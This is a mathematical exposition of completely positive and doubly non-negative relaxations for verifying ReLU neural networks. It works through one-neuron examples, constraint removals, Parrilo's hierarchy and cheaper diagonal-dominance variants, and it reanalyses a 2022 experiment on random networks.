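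The two programs differ most in their relaxations. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the mixed-integer constraints leaves λ⁺/u + λ⁻/(−l) ≤ 1. Substituting λ⁻ = λ⁺ − z gives the upper side of the triangle, so the usual linear relaxation of the mixed-integer program is the triangle relaxation. To relax the completely positive program, one can keep all the equations and enlarge only the cone, for example to the doubly non-negative matrices, which are positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. By Theorem 4.2, every factor of such a matrix still satisfies the equations between layers, but its entries may be negative.

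## What goes wrong when each constraint is removed

A relaxation can enlarge the cone, drop some of the equations, or both. Brown and colleagues point out that several published verifiers omit equations that the exact program contains. Removing constraints from the one-neuron example while keeping the completely positive cone shows how much each omission loosens the bound. The example maximises (λ⁺ + λ⁻)/2 and has exact value 1/2. A semidefinite verifier that omits the same equation and adds no other constraints gives a bound at least as loose, because its cone contains every completely positive matrix.

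The examples below list the factors of a lifted matrix, each divided by its weight entry, with entries in the order (λ⁺, λ⁻, s₁, s₂, 1). A vector's share is its squared weight, which we used earlier as a probability. A linear equation fixes the average of an expression over the vectors, weighted by share, and its partner fixes the average of that expression's square.

### Removing constraints from the one-neuron program

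Without complementarity, the bound is infinite. For every t ≥ 0, the vector (t, t, 1, 1, 1) describes the input x = 0, satisfies both linear equations and both partners, and has objective value t. Lifting does not cause this failure, since the original problem is also unbounded without complementarity.

Now restore complementarity and remove the two input self-quadratic constraints. Consider

```
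(t, 0, 1, 1, 1)    share 1/2    x = t
(0, t, 1, 1, 1)    share 1/2    x = −t
```

The average of x is 0 and both slack variables are 1, so the linear equations hold. For t > 1, neither input lies in [−1, 1], but the two errors cancel in the average. The objective is t/2, which grows without limit as t increases, so the bound is again infinite. The partner of the first equation would exclude this matrix because it requires the average of (x + s₁)² to be 1, and here that average is 1 + t².

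If only the partner for x ≤ 1 is missing, the error is finite. The other pair still forces x ≥ −1 in every vector, and the remaining linear equation keeps the average of x at or below 1. Since |x| equals x plus twice its negative part, which is at most 1, the average of |x| is at most 1 + 2 = 3, and the objective is at most 3/2. Giving x = −1 a share of 1 − q and x = 2/q − 1 a share of q, with s₁ = 0 in both vectors, makes the average of x exactly 1 and the objective 3/2 − q. As q shrinks, the objective approaches 3/2, while the second value of x has a smaller share and moves further outside the interval.

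Removing the two input linear equations does much less harm if their partners stay. The best matrix has the factors

```
(√2, 0, 0, √2, 1)    share 1/2    x = √2
(0, √2, √2, 0, 1)    share 1/2    x = −√2
```

x + s₁ is √2 in the first vector and 0 in the second, so its average square is 1, as the partner constraint requires. −x + s₂ is 0 in the first vector and √2 in the second, so its average square is also 1. The objective is √2/2 ≈ 0.707.

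No other matrix gives a larger objective value. When x is positive, x² ≤ (x + s₁)² because s₁ is non-negative, so the vectors with positive x contribute at most 1 to the average of x². Similarly, when x is negative, x² ≤ (−x + s₂)², so those vectors also contribute at most 1. The average of x² is therefore at most 2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average of |x| is at most √2. By complementarity, the objective is half the average of |x|, so it is at most √2/2. Factors of weight zero add to the squares but not to the objective, so they cannot raise this bound.

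If only the linear equation for x ≤ 1 is removed, the bound is 5/8. The inputs x = 2, with share 1/4, and x = −1, with share 3/4, attain it through the vectors (2, 0, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 1), respectively. To show that the bound cannot be larger, let q be the share of positive inputs. These inputs contribute at most √q to the average of |x|, by Cauchy–Schwarz, and the others contribute at most 1 − q. The sum √q + 1 − q is largest at q = 1/4, where it equals 5/4.

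The two constraints in a pair therefore differ in strength. Constraining an average of squares limits how far any substantial share of the inputs can stray, whereas constraining a plain average allows errors of any size as long as they cancel. When Brown and colleagues tested random networks with a relaxed cone, they also found that omitting the input linear equations did the least harm.

### A hidden neuron with its own equation

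So far a single pair (λ⁺, λ⁻) has served as both the input and the neuron. In a larger network, a layer equation connects them. To include one here, give the input the parts λ₀⁺ and λ₀⁻, give the neuron the parts λ₁⁺ and λ₁⁻, and add

```
λ₁⁺ − λ₁⁻ − λ₀⁺ + λ₀⁻ = 0
```

with its partner. The objective becomes λ₁⁺ − (λ₀⁺ − λ₀⁻)/2, and its maximum is still 1/2. Without the layer's self-quadratic constraint, the following vectors, in the order (λ₀⁺, λ₀⁻, λ₁⁺, λ₁⁻, s₁, s₂, 1), are feasible:

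```
(0, 0, t, 0, 1, 1, 1)    share 1/2
(0, 0, 0, t, 1, 1, 1)    share 1/2
```

The input is 0 in both vectors, but the neuron's pre-activation value is t in one and −t in the other, so it agrees with the input only on average. ReLU sets the negative value to 0, which makes the average output t/2. Because t can be arbitrarily large, the bound is infinite. Tight input constraints cannot prevent this, because both vectors satisfy them exactly. In a deeper network, applying the same construction to a hidden neuron makes the bound infinite whenever increasing that neuron's output without limit would improve the objective without limit.

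Removing the layer's linear equation while keeping its partner has no effect in this example. Because the right-hand side is 0, the partner sets a sum of squares to 0, so each square is 0 and every factor still satisfies the linear equation.

A non-zero bias changes this. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 on the whole interval, so the objective is −x/2 and its maximum is 1/2. The partner now requires the squared difference between the neuron's pre-activation value and x to average 1, and a bias of +1 satisfies this as well as a bias of −1. The single vector (1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 2, 1) has x = 1 and output 2, so its objective value is 3/2. This is the largest value possible under the remaining constraints, because the objective never exceeds 1/2 plus the absolute value of that difference, which averages at most 1.

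| Constraint removed | Bound (exact value 1/2) | Factors that give it |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity at the neuron | infinite | x = 0, both parts equal to t |
| Both input self-quadratic constraints | infinite | x = t and x = −t, half each |
| Self-quadratic constraint for x ≤ 1 only | 3/2, approached but not attained | x = −1 mostly, rarely a very large x |
| Both input linear equations | √2/2 ≈ 0.707 | x = √2 and x = −√2, half each |
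| Linear equation for x ≤ 1 only | 5/8 | x = 2 with share 1/4, x = −1 with share 3/4 |
| Layer self-quadratic constraint | infinite | x = 0, pre-activation values t and −t, half each |
| Layer linear equation, bias 0 | 1/2 | no change |
| Layer linear equation, bias −1 | 3/2 | x = 1, pre-activation value 2 instead of 0 |

### What minimality means

Brown and colleagues call their formulation minimal because, they say, removing any constraint "fundamentally misrepresents the neural network computation". They infer this from their results on factors, chiefly Theorem 4.2, and do not show for each constraint that removing it changes the optimal value. The examples above fill much of that gap by giving, for each kind of constraint, a network on which removing it loosens the bound.

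The claim fails for some constraints on some networks. For example, the maximum of −ReLU(x) over [−1, 1] is 0, and dropping complementarity doesn't change it, because a larger λ⁺ only lowers the objective. Whether a constraint matters thus depends on the weights and the safety rule. "Minimal" can at most mean that each kind of constraint is needed for some networks.

Even in this reading, the linear equation of a neuron with bias 0 is an exception. As the earlier example showed, it follows from its partner, so removing it leaves the set of feasible matrices unchanged. This case is common enough to matter. In the network Brown and colleagues use to illustrate an exact relaxation, eight of the eleven layer equations have bias 0.

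Complementarity at the input and output neurons is a less clear case. The network uses an input only through the difference λ₀⁺ − λ₀⁻, and the objective uses an output only through λₙ⁺ − λₙ⁻. Adding the same amount to both parts therefore affects no other neuron, and the optimal value stays at OPT without these constraints. In a network with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, three of the 13 complementarity constraints are unnecessary in this sense. (With the misprinted layer equation, which feeds λ₀⁺ alone into the first layer, the input constraints would matter.)

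One can defend minimality here with a stricter definition of exactness. Brown and colleagues require both that the optimal value be correct and that the column λ of an optimal matrix be a mixture of worst-case states. Without complementarity at the inputs, λ₀⁺ and λ₀⁻ can both be arbitrarily large, and λ is no longer such a mixture. The feasible set also becomes unbounded, so the earlier argument that the dual bounds approach the exact value no longer applies. Neither is a decisive objection to removing the constraint for someone who needs only the value of the exact program.

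A minimal list of equations is also not necessarily the shortest, because a different list with fewer equations may describe the same set even when no equation can be deleted from the first.

### One equation instead of many

A linear equation and its partner merge into the single equation

```
v² − 2vVλ + VΛVᵀ = 0,
```

the lifted form of (Vλ − v)² = 0. In terms of the factors, the left side is

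```
Σ (Vλ⁽ᵏ⁾ − ξ⁽ᵏ⁾v)².
```

The left side of the merged equation is zero exactly when Vλ⁽ᵏ⁾ = ξ⁽ᵏ⁾v for every k, as Theorem 4.2 concludes. The merged equation is therefore equivalent to the pair of equations, and this calculation proves the theorem without the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The middle term also keeps the sign of v, which the partner equation loses. For the false state with bias +1, the merged left side is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

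The merged equations can in turn be added together. Each left side is a sum of squares, and no entry Λ[λ⁺, λ⁻] of a completely positive matrix is negative. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so the equation

```
Σ over rows (v² − 2vVλ + VΛVᵀ)  +  Σ over neurons Λ[λ⁺, λ⁻]  =  0
```

enforces every constraint of the exact program at once. Apart from the corner entry 1, it is the only equation left. The network with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output previously needed 43. In the one-neuron example it replaces five equations and reads

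```
2Λ[λ⁺,λ⁺] + 2Λ[λ⁻,λ⁻] − 3Λ[λ⁺,λ⁻] + Λ[s₁,s₁] + Λ[s₂,s₂]
    + 2Λ[λ⁺,s₁] − 2Λ[λ⁻,s₁] − 2Λ[λ⁺,s₂] + 2Λ[λ⁻,s₂]
    − 2s₁ − 2s₂ + 2 = 0
```

The average of the two optimal states satisfies it because the left side is 1 + 1 − 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 − 2 − 2 + 0 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0.

Squaring before adding is essential. The sum of the two original linear equations is s₁ + s₂ = 2, which says nothing about x.

The device predates its possible use in verification by a decade. In *A Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Optimization Model for Completely Positive Cone Programming*, Arima, Kim and Kojima (2012) studied problems in which one equation fixes the scale and all others have right-hand side 0. They proved exactness by treating each factor of the completely positive matrix separately, and noted that equations with non-negative left-hand sides can be added into one. For a binary variable u, the expression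 u(1 − u) is negative when u > 1, so one can require it to be 0 only after the linear equations have ensured u ≤ 1. This gives three equations, including the one for the scale. Two suffice if a slack variable w = 1 − u turns the binary condition into the complementarity constraint uw = 0. Verification problems already have complementarity constraints, so they don't need the linear equations to be imposed first.

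Merging is also safe in a larger cone. For problems with linear and complementarity constraints, the form that verification takes, Kim, Kojima and Toh (2013) prove in *A Lagrangian-DNN Relaxation* (DNN means "doubly non-negative") that adding up the equations leaves the bound unchanged for every closed cone between the rank-one matrices with non-negative factors and the doubly non-negative cone. The proof again uses only the non-negativity of the terms. Without non-negative entries, merging would be unsafe because a negative Λ[λ⁺, λ⁻] could offset a positive square.

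Kim and colleagues also identify what a program loses if it contains only the linear equations. For any positive semidefinite lifted matrix, the merged equation implies both Vλ = v and

```
VΛ = vλᵀ,
```

the lifted form of the linear equation multiplied by each variable in turn. In the hidden-neuron example, the row for λ₁⁺ requires Λ[λ₁⁺, λ₁⁺] − Λ[λ₁⁺, λ₁⁻] to equal Λ[λ₁⁺, λ₀⁺] − Λ[λ₁⁺, λ₀⁻]. The factors that made the bound infinite give t²/2 on the left and 0 on the right.

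### What merging costs in the dual

Merging leaves the set of feasible matrices unchanged but alters the dual problem. Each equation in the original program has its own multiplier in a proof of a bound, whereas the merged program has one multiplier for everything. Arima, Kim and Kojima (2012), in *Simplified Copositive and Lagrangian Relaxations for Linearly Constrained Quadratic Optimization Problems*, show the consequence on the problem of minimising 2u subject to u = 1 and u ≥ 0. Its value is 2. With a multiplier τ for the merged equation, the best provable bound is the minimum of

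```
2u + τ(u − 1)²   over u ≥ 0.
```

For τ > 1, the minimum is 2 − 1/τ, at u = 1 − 1/τ. The bounds approach 2 as τ grows but never reach it. When the linear equation is listed separately, the identity 2u − 2(u − 1) = 2 immediately proves the bound 2, so merging loses a finite proof here.

In the one-neuron example, merging the multipliers does not discard a dual solution that proves the bound 1/2, because none exists even with separate multipliers. For any τ ≥ 1, the merged program gives the bound 1/2 + 1/(16τ). At τ = 1 this is 0.5625, which is enough to prove that the objective never exceeds 0.6.

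Arima and colleagues also show that the merged program has no interior feasible point. Every feasible matrix has rank at most its number of rows minus the number of independent linear equations. This bound is 5 − 2 = 3 in the one-neuron program and 31 − 15 = 16 in the larger network. The separate pairs force the same low rank, so the merging is not the cause.

One remedy is to move the merged equation into the objective as a penalty with weight τ, so that the only remaining equation is the one on the corner entry. The penalised program does have interior feasible points, and the bound is the only unknown in its dual. Kim, Kojima and Toh (2019), in *A Newton-bracketing method for a simple conic optimization problem*, use this to search for the bound over the doubly non-negative cone.

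Kim and colleagues proved in their 2013 paper that the penalised bounds converge to the unpenalised one as τ grows, assuming that the linear equations have a bounded set of non-negative solutions. Verification programs violate this assumption for the same reason that they violate Burer's. But the proof needs only the weaker condition that no non-zero doubly non-negative matrix satisfies all the equations when their right-hand sides and the corner entry are 0.

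Verification programs meet this weaker condition, by nearly the same argument that ruled out factors of weight zero. Each column of such a matrix satisfies the same linear equations as those factors, so the two parts of each input are equal in it. Complementarity makes the entry for λ₀⁻ zero in the column for λ₀⁺, although it need not hold within each column. Since the two parts are equal, the diagonal entry for λ₀⁺ is also zero, and so is the rest of its row because the matrix is positive semidefinite. The same holds for λ₀⁻ and then for each later layer.

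## Replacing the completely positive cone with one a solver can handle

A solver can handle the equations of the exact program, so the natural relaxation keeps all of them and enlarges only the cone. Brown and colleagues use the doubly non-negative relaxation, which requires only that the lifted matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix satisfies both conditions, so the relaxation's minimum is a lower bound on OPT. How much the larger cone loosens this bound is easier to see by starting with positive semidefiniteness alone and then requiring non-negative entries.

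### Constraints on factors and constraints on their sum

If the matrix is only required to be positive semidefinite, every factor still satisfies the linear equations by Theorem 4.2, but its entries, including the slack variables, may be negative. The program writes an inequality Vλ ≤ v as Vλ + s = v, so individual factors can violate the inequality when s has negative entries.

Corollary 4.2.1 of Brown and colleagues states the difference. If the lifted matrix is completely positive, each factor satisfies the inequality:

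```
Vλ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ ξ⁽ᵏ⁾v    for every k
```

If the matrix is only positive semidefinite and its column s is non-negative, the inequality holds only for the weighted sum:

```
Σ ξ⁽ᵏ⁾Vλ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ v
```

The conditions λ⁺ ≥ 0 and λ⁻ ≥ 0 weaken in the same way, so the products λ⁺⁽ᵏ⁾λ⁻⁽ᵏ⁾ can cancel in the sum over k even when individual factors do not satisfy the ReLU.

Brown and colleagues draw this as a picture, which also gives the size of the error. For one neuron, collect the outputs λ⁺⁽ᵏ⁾ of all the factors in a vector z, the pre-activation values in a vector ẑ, and the weights in a vector ξ, which has length 1. Complementarity says that z·(z − ẑ) = 0. This places z on the sphere that has the segment from 0 to ẑ as a diameter. If all factors are non-negative, then z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ entry by entry, and the only point of the sphere that qualifies is the ReLU of ẑ. If only the weighted sums are non-negative,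 the conditions shrink to ξ·z ≥ 0 and ξ·z ≥ ξ·ẑ, and part of the sphere remains available. The output that the objective uses is ξ·z. Since the sphere has centre ẑ/2 and radius |ẑ|/2, this output can be as large as

```
(ξ·ẑ + |ẑ|)/2.
```

Here ξ·ẑ is the pre-activation value in the column λ, and |ẑ|² is the lifted form of its square.

In the one-neuron example, which maximises ReLU(x) − x/2 over x in [−1, 1], let M be the lifted value of x². The output is then at most (x + √M)/2, so the objective is at most √M/2. The following vectors, in the order (λ⁺, λ⁻, s₁, s₂, 1), attain this value with M = t²:

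```
(t, 0, 1 − t, 1 + t, 1)    share 1/2    x = t
(0, t, 1 + t, 1 − t, 1)    share 1/2    x = −t
```

Both vectors satisfy the two input equations and complementarity, so the matrix satisfies every equation of the exact program. The averages in the column λ are t/2, t/2, 1 and 1, all nonnegative. But t can be arbitrarily large, so the bound is infinite. When t > 1, the first vector has s₁ = 1 − t < 0, which allows an input outside [−1, 1].

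These two vectors violate the input bounds and obey the ReLU. The same matrix also has factors that do the opposite, because rotating the factors among themselves leaves the sum of their outer products unchanged:

```
(t/2,  t/2,  1, 1, 1)    weight 1    x = 0
(t/2, −t/2, −t, t, 0)    weight 0
```

The first factor describes a permitted input, x = 0, but gives the neuron an output of t/2. Its product λ⁺λ⁻ is t²/4, which the second factor cancels with −t²/4. Whether the relaxation violates the ReLU or the input bounds therefore depends on which factorisation one computes. For t > 1, no factorisation of this matrix has only non-negative entries.

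### What non-negative entries restore

The entry Λ[s₁, s₂] is the lifted form of (1 − x)(1 + x), so it equals 1 − M. Requiring it to be non-negative gives M ≤ 1, and the bound √M/2 falls to 1/2, the exact value. One non-negative entry is enough here. The same conclusion follows from an identity that holds for every state satisfying the input equations and complementarity:

```
2(1 − λ⁺ − λ⁻) = (1 − λ⁺ − λ⁻)² + s₁s₂
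```

The lifted form of the square is non-negative for any positive semidefinite matrix, and the lifted form of s₁s₂ is the entry just required to be non-negative. So λ⁺ + λ⁻ ≤ 1, and the objective is at most 1/2. Every dual solution of the doubly non-negative relaxation is a proof of this kind, which adds up squares and non-negative multiples of products of two variables.

Lifting the product of two different linear inequalities gives a cross-quadratic constraint. With slack variables, the constraint from Vᵢλ ≤ vᵢ and Vⱼλ ≤ vⱼ is Λ[sᵢ, sⱼ] ≥ 0. By Corollary 4.2.2 of Brown and colleagues, the doubly non-negative relaxation already implies every cross-quadratic constraint formed from its inequalities, provided each inequality has its pair of equations, so adding these constraints cannot tighten the relaxation.

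For the one-neuron example, the doubly non-negative relaxation loses nothing for any objective. The equations determine the whole matrix from λ⁺, λ⁻, A = Λ[λ⁺, λ⁺] and B = Λ[λ⁻, λ⁻]. The entry Λ[λ⁺, s₁] equals λ⁺ − A, so A ≤ λ⁺, and similarly B ≤ λ⁻. Positive semidefiniteness adds

```
(λ⁺)²/A + (λ⁻)²/B ≤ 1
```

when A and B are positive. (If A is 0, then λ⁺ is 0 and its term drops out.) A mixture of forward passes can produce exactly these numbers. Inputs in [0, 1] with total share π can have the averages λ⁺ and A whenever (λ⁺)²/π ≤ A ≤ λ⁺, and inputs in [−1, 0] with share 1 − π can have λ⁻ and B under the matching condition. A suitable π exists because the two fractions add up to at most 1. So every feasible matrix is a mixture of forward passes, although it has five rows.

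Larger networks have no such guarantee, but their bounds are finite because the feasible set of the relaxation is bounded. By the argument for the penalised program, no non-zero doubly non-negative matrix satisfies the equations of a verification program when the right-hand sides and the corner entry are 0.

### Where the doubly non-negative cone is too large

The doubly non-negative and completely positive cones coincide for matrices with at most four rows. Vargas and Laurent (2023), in *Copositive matrices, sums of squares and the stability number of a graph*, credit the equivalent statement about copositive matrices to Diananda. With five rows the cones separate. Arrange five variables in a ring and let φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. The matrix

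```
φ  1  0  0  1
1  φ  1  0  0
0  1  φ  1  0
0  0  1  φ  1
1  0  0  1  φ
```

has φ on the diagonal, 1 for each pair of neighbours in the ring and 0 for every other pair. Its eigenvalues are φ + 2cos(2πk/5), the smallest of which is φ − φ = 0. It is therefore positive semidefinite and, having no negative entries, doubly non-negative.

Suppose the matrix were a sum of outer products zzᵀ with non-negative vectors z. Each 0 in the matrix then acts as a complementarity constraint, so at least one of any two non-neighbouring entries of z is zero. The non-zero entries of each z therefore lie within a pair of neighbouring positions. Assign each z to one such pair. The vectors assigned to a pair must together produce its off-diagonal entry of 1, so their two contributions to the diagonal have a product of at least 1 and a sum of at least 2. The five pairs together need a diagonal sum of at least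 10, but the diagonal sums to 5φ ≈ 8.09, so the matrix is not completely positive.

This counting argument can be written as an inequality using the Horn matrix H, which has −1 for each pair of neighbours in the ring and 1 everywhere else, including the diagonal. *Demystifying the characterization of SDP matrices in mathematical programming* (2022) uses H to show that the completely positive cone is strictly smaller.

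The inner product of H with the ring matrix is 5φ − 10 ≈ −1.91. (A scaled copy of the ring matrix appears in *Conic approach to quantum graph parameters* (2013), with the inner product 5(2 − √5) ≈ −1.18.) H is copositive, so its inner product with any completely positive matrix is non-negative. To see that H is copositive, count positions around the ring and use an identity due to Parrilo, given here in the numbering above:

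```
(Σ yᵢ) · yᵀHy  =  Σ yᵢ(Hy)ᵢ²  +  4 Σ yᵢ yᵢ₊₂ yᵢ₋₂
```

If every yᵢ is non-negative, every term on the right is non-negative, so yᵀHy ≥ 0. However, H is not the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a non-negative one, because any such sum has a non-negative inner product with the ring matrix, and H has a negative one. The inequality therefore can't be proved by writing yᵀHy as a sum of squares of linear expressions and non-negative multiples of products yᵢyⱼ.

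Replacing the completely positive cone with the doubly non-negative cone can loosen a bound, as it does in the stable set problem, from which Dickinson and Gijben derived the hardness of the completely positive cone. The largest stable set in a ring of five vertices has two vertices, but the replacement raises the maximum in their formula from 2 to √5 ≈ 2.24. The earlier ring matrix attains this maximum once its positions are renumbered and its entries are divided by 5φ.

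Verification programs force only the entries Λ[λ⁺, λ⁻] to be zero, so the ring pattern doesn't arise from complementarity alone. Still, the doubly non-negative relaxation, like every other tractable one, has a gap on some networks unless P = NP, because a solver can compute its bound in polynomial time to any fixed accuracy.

### Parrilo's hierarchy

Parrilo's identity also suggests a remedy. Squares and pairwise products cannot prove that yᵀHy is non-negative, but they come close: multiplying the expression by the sum of the variables first makes a proof possible. In his thesis of 2000, Parrilo developed this idea into a sequence of cones. A symmetric matrix Q belongs to level r if

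```
(Σ xᵢ²)ʳ · Σ Qᵢⱼ xᵢ² xⱼ²
```

is a sum of squares of polynomials. The variables appear squared because xᵢ² takes every non-negative value as xᵢ ranges over all real numbers. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p = mᵀGm for a positive semidefinite matrix G, where m lists the monomials of up to half its degree, so each level leads to a semidefinite program.

These cones lie inside the copositive cone and grow with r, so their duals contain the completely positive cone and shrink as r increases. Level 0 consists of every sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a non-negative matrix, and its dual is the doubly non-negative cone. Level 1 contains the Horn matrix, so its dual excludes the ring matrix.

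Vargas and Laurent describe level 1 using n positive semidefinite matrices, each with n rows, where n is the number of rows of Q. Translated to the dual side, a lifted matrix X passes the level-1 test if there are non-negative numbers Tᵢⱼₖ, independent of the order of the indices, such that

```
for each i, the matrix with entries Tᵢⱼₖ is positive semidefinite
Σᵢ Tᵢⱼₖ = Xⱼₖ
```

If X is the outer product of a non-zero, non-negative vector z with itself, the numbers zᵢzⱼzₖ/Σz meet these conditions. So level 1 adds unknowns for triple products, just as lifting added unknowns for pairwise products.

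As r increases, the bounds for a verification problem converge to OPT. The dual cones have the completely positive cone as their intersection, and the feasible sets are closed, nested and bounded from level 0 onwards. But no fixed level is exact for every copositive matrix with five or more rows. Vargas and Laurent give a proof by Dickinson, Dür, Gijben and Hildebrand, which works by changing units. Take a copositive matrix outside level 0, such as H, and multiply its i-th row and column by a positive number dᵢ. The result is still copositive. If all rescaled matrices belonged to level r, then in the original units

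```
(Σ zᵢ²/dᵢ)ʳ · Σ Hᵢⱼ zᵢ² zⱼ²
```

would be a sum of squares for every choice of the dᵢ. Keep d₁ = 1 and let the others grow without limit. The first factor tends to z₁²ʳ, and one can divide this power out of every square in the sum. What remains says that H belongs to level 0, a contradiction.

The level at which a proof appears can therefore depend on how the variables are scaled, which suggests that the scaling of a network's neurons matters. Every 5×5 copositive matrix with ones on the diagonal belongs to level 1, according to Vargas and Laurent, and every other 5×5 copositive matrix belongs to some level. With six or more rows, some copositive matrices belong to no level. These lie on the boundary of the cone, so the bounds still converge, but they may not reach the exact value at any finite level.

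### How large the matrices become

The lifted matrix has 2N + m + 1 rows, which came to 31 for the network with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. A small classifier for 28 × 28 images, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs, has N = 994. A box around the image gives m = 1,568, so the matrix has 3,557 rows. For a matrix with n rows, level r has "n + r + 1 choose r + 2" unknowns without simplification.

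| Network on a box | Rows | Distinct entries (level 0) | Unknowns at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-10-1 | 31 | 496 | 5,456 |
| 784-100-100-10 | 3,557 | about 6.3 million | about 7.5 billion |

At level 0, the classifier's program also needs a non-negativity condition for each of the 6.3 million entries. Level 1 replaces the single semidefinite condition with 3,557 of them. Even level 0 is hard for standard interior-point solvers, whose memory use grows as n⁴ according to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020). Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels scale poorly and leave their use in verification to future work.

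Part of the size comes from encoding each input on a box with four variables: two parts and two slack variables. Measuring each input from its lower limit makes it non-negative, so one variable and one slack are enough. The classifier's matrix then has 1,989 rows and about 2 million distinct entries. The program is still exact, but its doubly non-negative relaxation may be looser because it no longer includes the conditions on products involving the discarded variables.

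### Cheaper tests than positive semidefiniteness

Going below level 0 also saves computation. *Sum of Squares Basis Pursuit with Linear and Second Order Cone Programming* (2015) defines two properties of symmetric matrices that imply positive semidefiniteness. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. It is scaled diagonally dominant if multiplying its rows and columns by suitable positive numbers makes it diagonally dominant. A solver can impose the first property by linear programming and the second by second-order cone programming, which takes less computation than semidefinite programming.

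*DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (Ahmadi and Majumdar, 2017) requires the matrix G in sum-of-squares proofs to be diagonally dominant or scaled diagonally dominant. Multiplying by powers of Σ xᵢ² again gives a hierarchy for each, which *Optimization over Structured Subsets of Positive Semidefinite Matrices via Column Generation* (2015) calls r-dsos and r-sdsos. Brown and colleagues recommend both as promising for their exact program. They also mention an earlier verifier by Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) that uses diagonal dominance to turn a semidefinite relaxation into a linear program, but with a larger gap.

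For a sound bound, the restriction has to apply to the proof, that is, to the dual. There it allows fewer proofs, so the bound can only get looser. On the lifted matrix X it has the opposite effect, replacing positive semidefiniteness with a weaker condition for every pair of rows i and j:

```
2|Xᵢⱼ| ≤ Xᵢᵢ + Xⱼⱼ     (diagonally dominant proofs)
Xᵢⱼ² ≤ Xᵢᵢ Xⱼⱼ         (scaled diagonally dominant proofs)
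```

Requiring X itself to be scaled diagonally dominant would be a mistake in a verifier. *Inner approximating the completely positive cone* (Gouveia, Pong and Saee, 2018) uses such matrices to approximate the cone from inside. The minimum over this smaller cone is at or above OPT, so it can show that a network is unsafe but not that it is safe.

The one-neuron example gives an idea of how much these cheaper versions lose. With all the equations and non-negative entries in place, both allow the matrix

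```
        λ⁺   λ⁻   s₁   s₂   1
λ⁺      1    0    0    1    1
λ⁻      0    1    1    0    1
s₁      0    1    1    0    1
s₂      1    0    0    1    1
1       1    1    1    1    1
```

whose objective value is 1, twice the exact maximum. To see that neither version allows more, note that exchanging λ⁺ with λ⁻ and s₁ with s₂ changes nothing in the problem, so one can average any solution with its mirror image. Then λ⁺ = λ⁻, both diagonal entries for these variables equal some A, and both diagonal entries for the slack variables equal some C. Either test gives 2Λ[λ⁻, s₁] ≤ A + C. The self-quadratic equation then implies

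```
1 ≥ 2A + C − (A + C) = A,
```

and the test for the pair λ⁺ and 1 gives 2λ⁺ ≤ A + 1 ≤ 2.

Part of the loss can be avoided by explicitly adding the equations VΛ = vλᵀ, obtained by multiplying each linear equation by each variable. The proof of Theorem 4.2 derives them from the paired constraints, but it requires the matrix to be a sum of outer products of real factors, which is true only of positive semidefinite matrices. In the matrix above, for example, multiplying the first input equation by λ⁻ gives 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Adding all these equations lowers the bound to 3/4 for diagonally dominant proofs and to the exact 1/2 for scaled ones. On larger problems, some loss is likely to remain. *Optimization over Structured Subsets* notes that accuracy generally falls and scalability rises from semidefinite to scaled diagonally dominant to diagonally dominant programs, and *A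 Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) also describes the two variants as a trade-off between computation time and quality.

### Removing constraints from the relaxation: the 2022 experiment

Brown and colleagues measured how much each constraint contributes to the doubly non-negative relaxation. They generated 100 networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output, drawing every weight and bias uniformly from [−1, 1]. The inputs ranged over the box [−1, 0.1]², and the safety rule required a non-negative output. They used Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, to find the true minimum for each network, and SCS, a first-order conic solver, to solve the relaxations. Both solvers ran with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

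With all constraints included, the relaxation was often exact on these networks. Zhang and colleagues later generated random networks the same way, including wider and deeper ones, and report that the relaxation was exact in all but two instances. Almost all of the error after removing a constraint is therefore due to its absence.

Brown and colleagues removed one group of constraints at a time: the input linear equations, the input self-quadratic constraints, the layer linear equations, the layer self-quadratic constraints, and the non-negativity of Λ. They always kept complementarity and λ ≥ 0, since published relaxations seldom omit these. Removing the input linear equations weakened the bounds least, and some remained exact. Relative errors ranged from 243 to 5.1 × 10⁴ without Λ ≥ 0, and from 63 to 4 × 10⁴ without the layer self-quadratic constraints. According to the caption, removing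 any group except the input linear equations makes the bounds "entirely uninformative", with gaps typically on the order of 10².

In their captions, Brown and colleagues call the plotted quantity "relative error" in one panel and "relative relaxation gap" in the other, but they give no formula. The usual definition is (OPT − p)/|OPT|, where OPT is the true minimum and p is the relaxed bound. By that definition, a relative error of 243 on a network with OPT = −1 means a bound of −244. The ratio can also be large when OPT is close to zero, even if the bound is good.

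The two quoted ranges cannot be true relaxation gaps, because either removal makes the relaxed bound −∞ for almost every network of this kind. Without the layer self-quadratic constraints, the earlier construction with pre-activation errors of +t and −t applies to any hidden neuron with a negative output weight and makes the objective unbounded below.

Without Λ ≥ 0, the slack variables may be negative in individual factors, so the inputs themselves can move by +t and −t, as in the one-neuron example. The average output of a neuron with a negative output weight again grows with t. Neurons with positive output weights need not offset this growth, because their average outputs can stay bounded. Since entries of either sign are allowed, such a neuron can output 0 in every factor if its average pre-activation value is negative, or output its pre-activation value unchanged if the average is positive.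 Only a network with no negative output weight avoids this growth, and the chance of drawing ten non-negative weights is 1 in 1,024.

The finite errors in these two cases therefore probably reflect where SCS stopped, so the values 243 and 63 do not establish that the first omission is worse than the second. The qualitative finding still holds in a stronger form, because either omission alone normally eliminates the bound.

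| Constraints removed | Reported relative error | Exact value of the relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|
| Λ ≥ 0 | 243 to 5.1 × 10⁴ | −∞ if any output weight is negative |
| Layer self-quadratic | 63 to 4 × 10⁴ | −∞ if any output weight is negative |
| Input self-quadratic | typically about 10² | −∞ for at least half of such networks on average |
| Layer linear | typically about 10² | finite, at least −31 |
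| Input linear | smallest, sometimes zero | finite |

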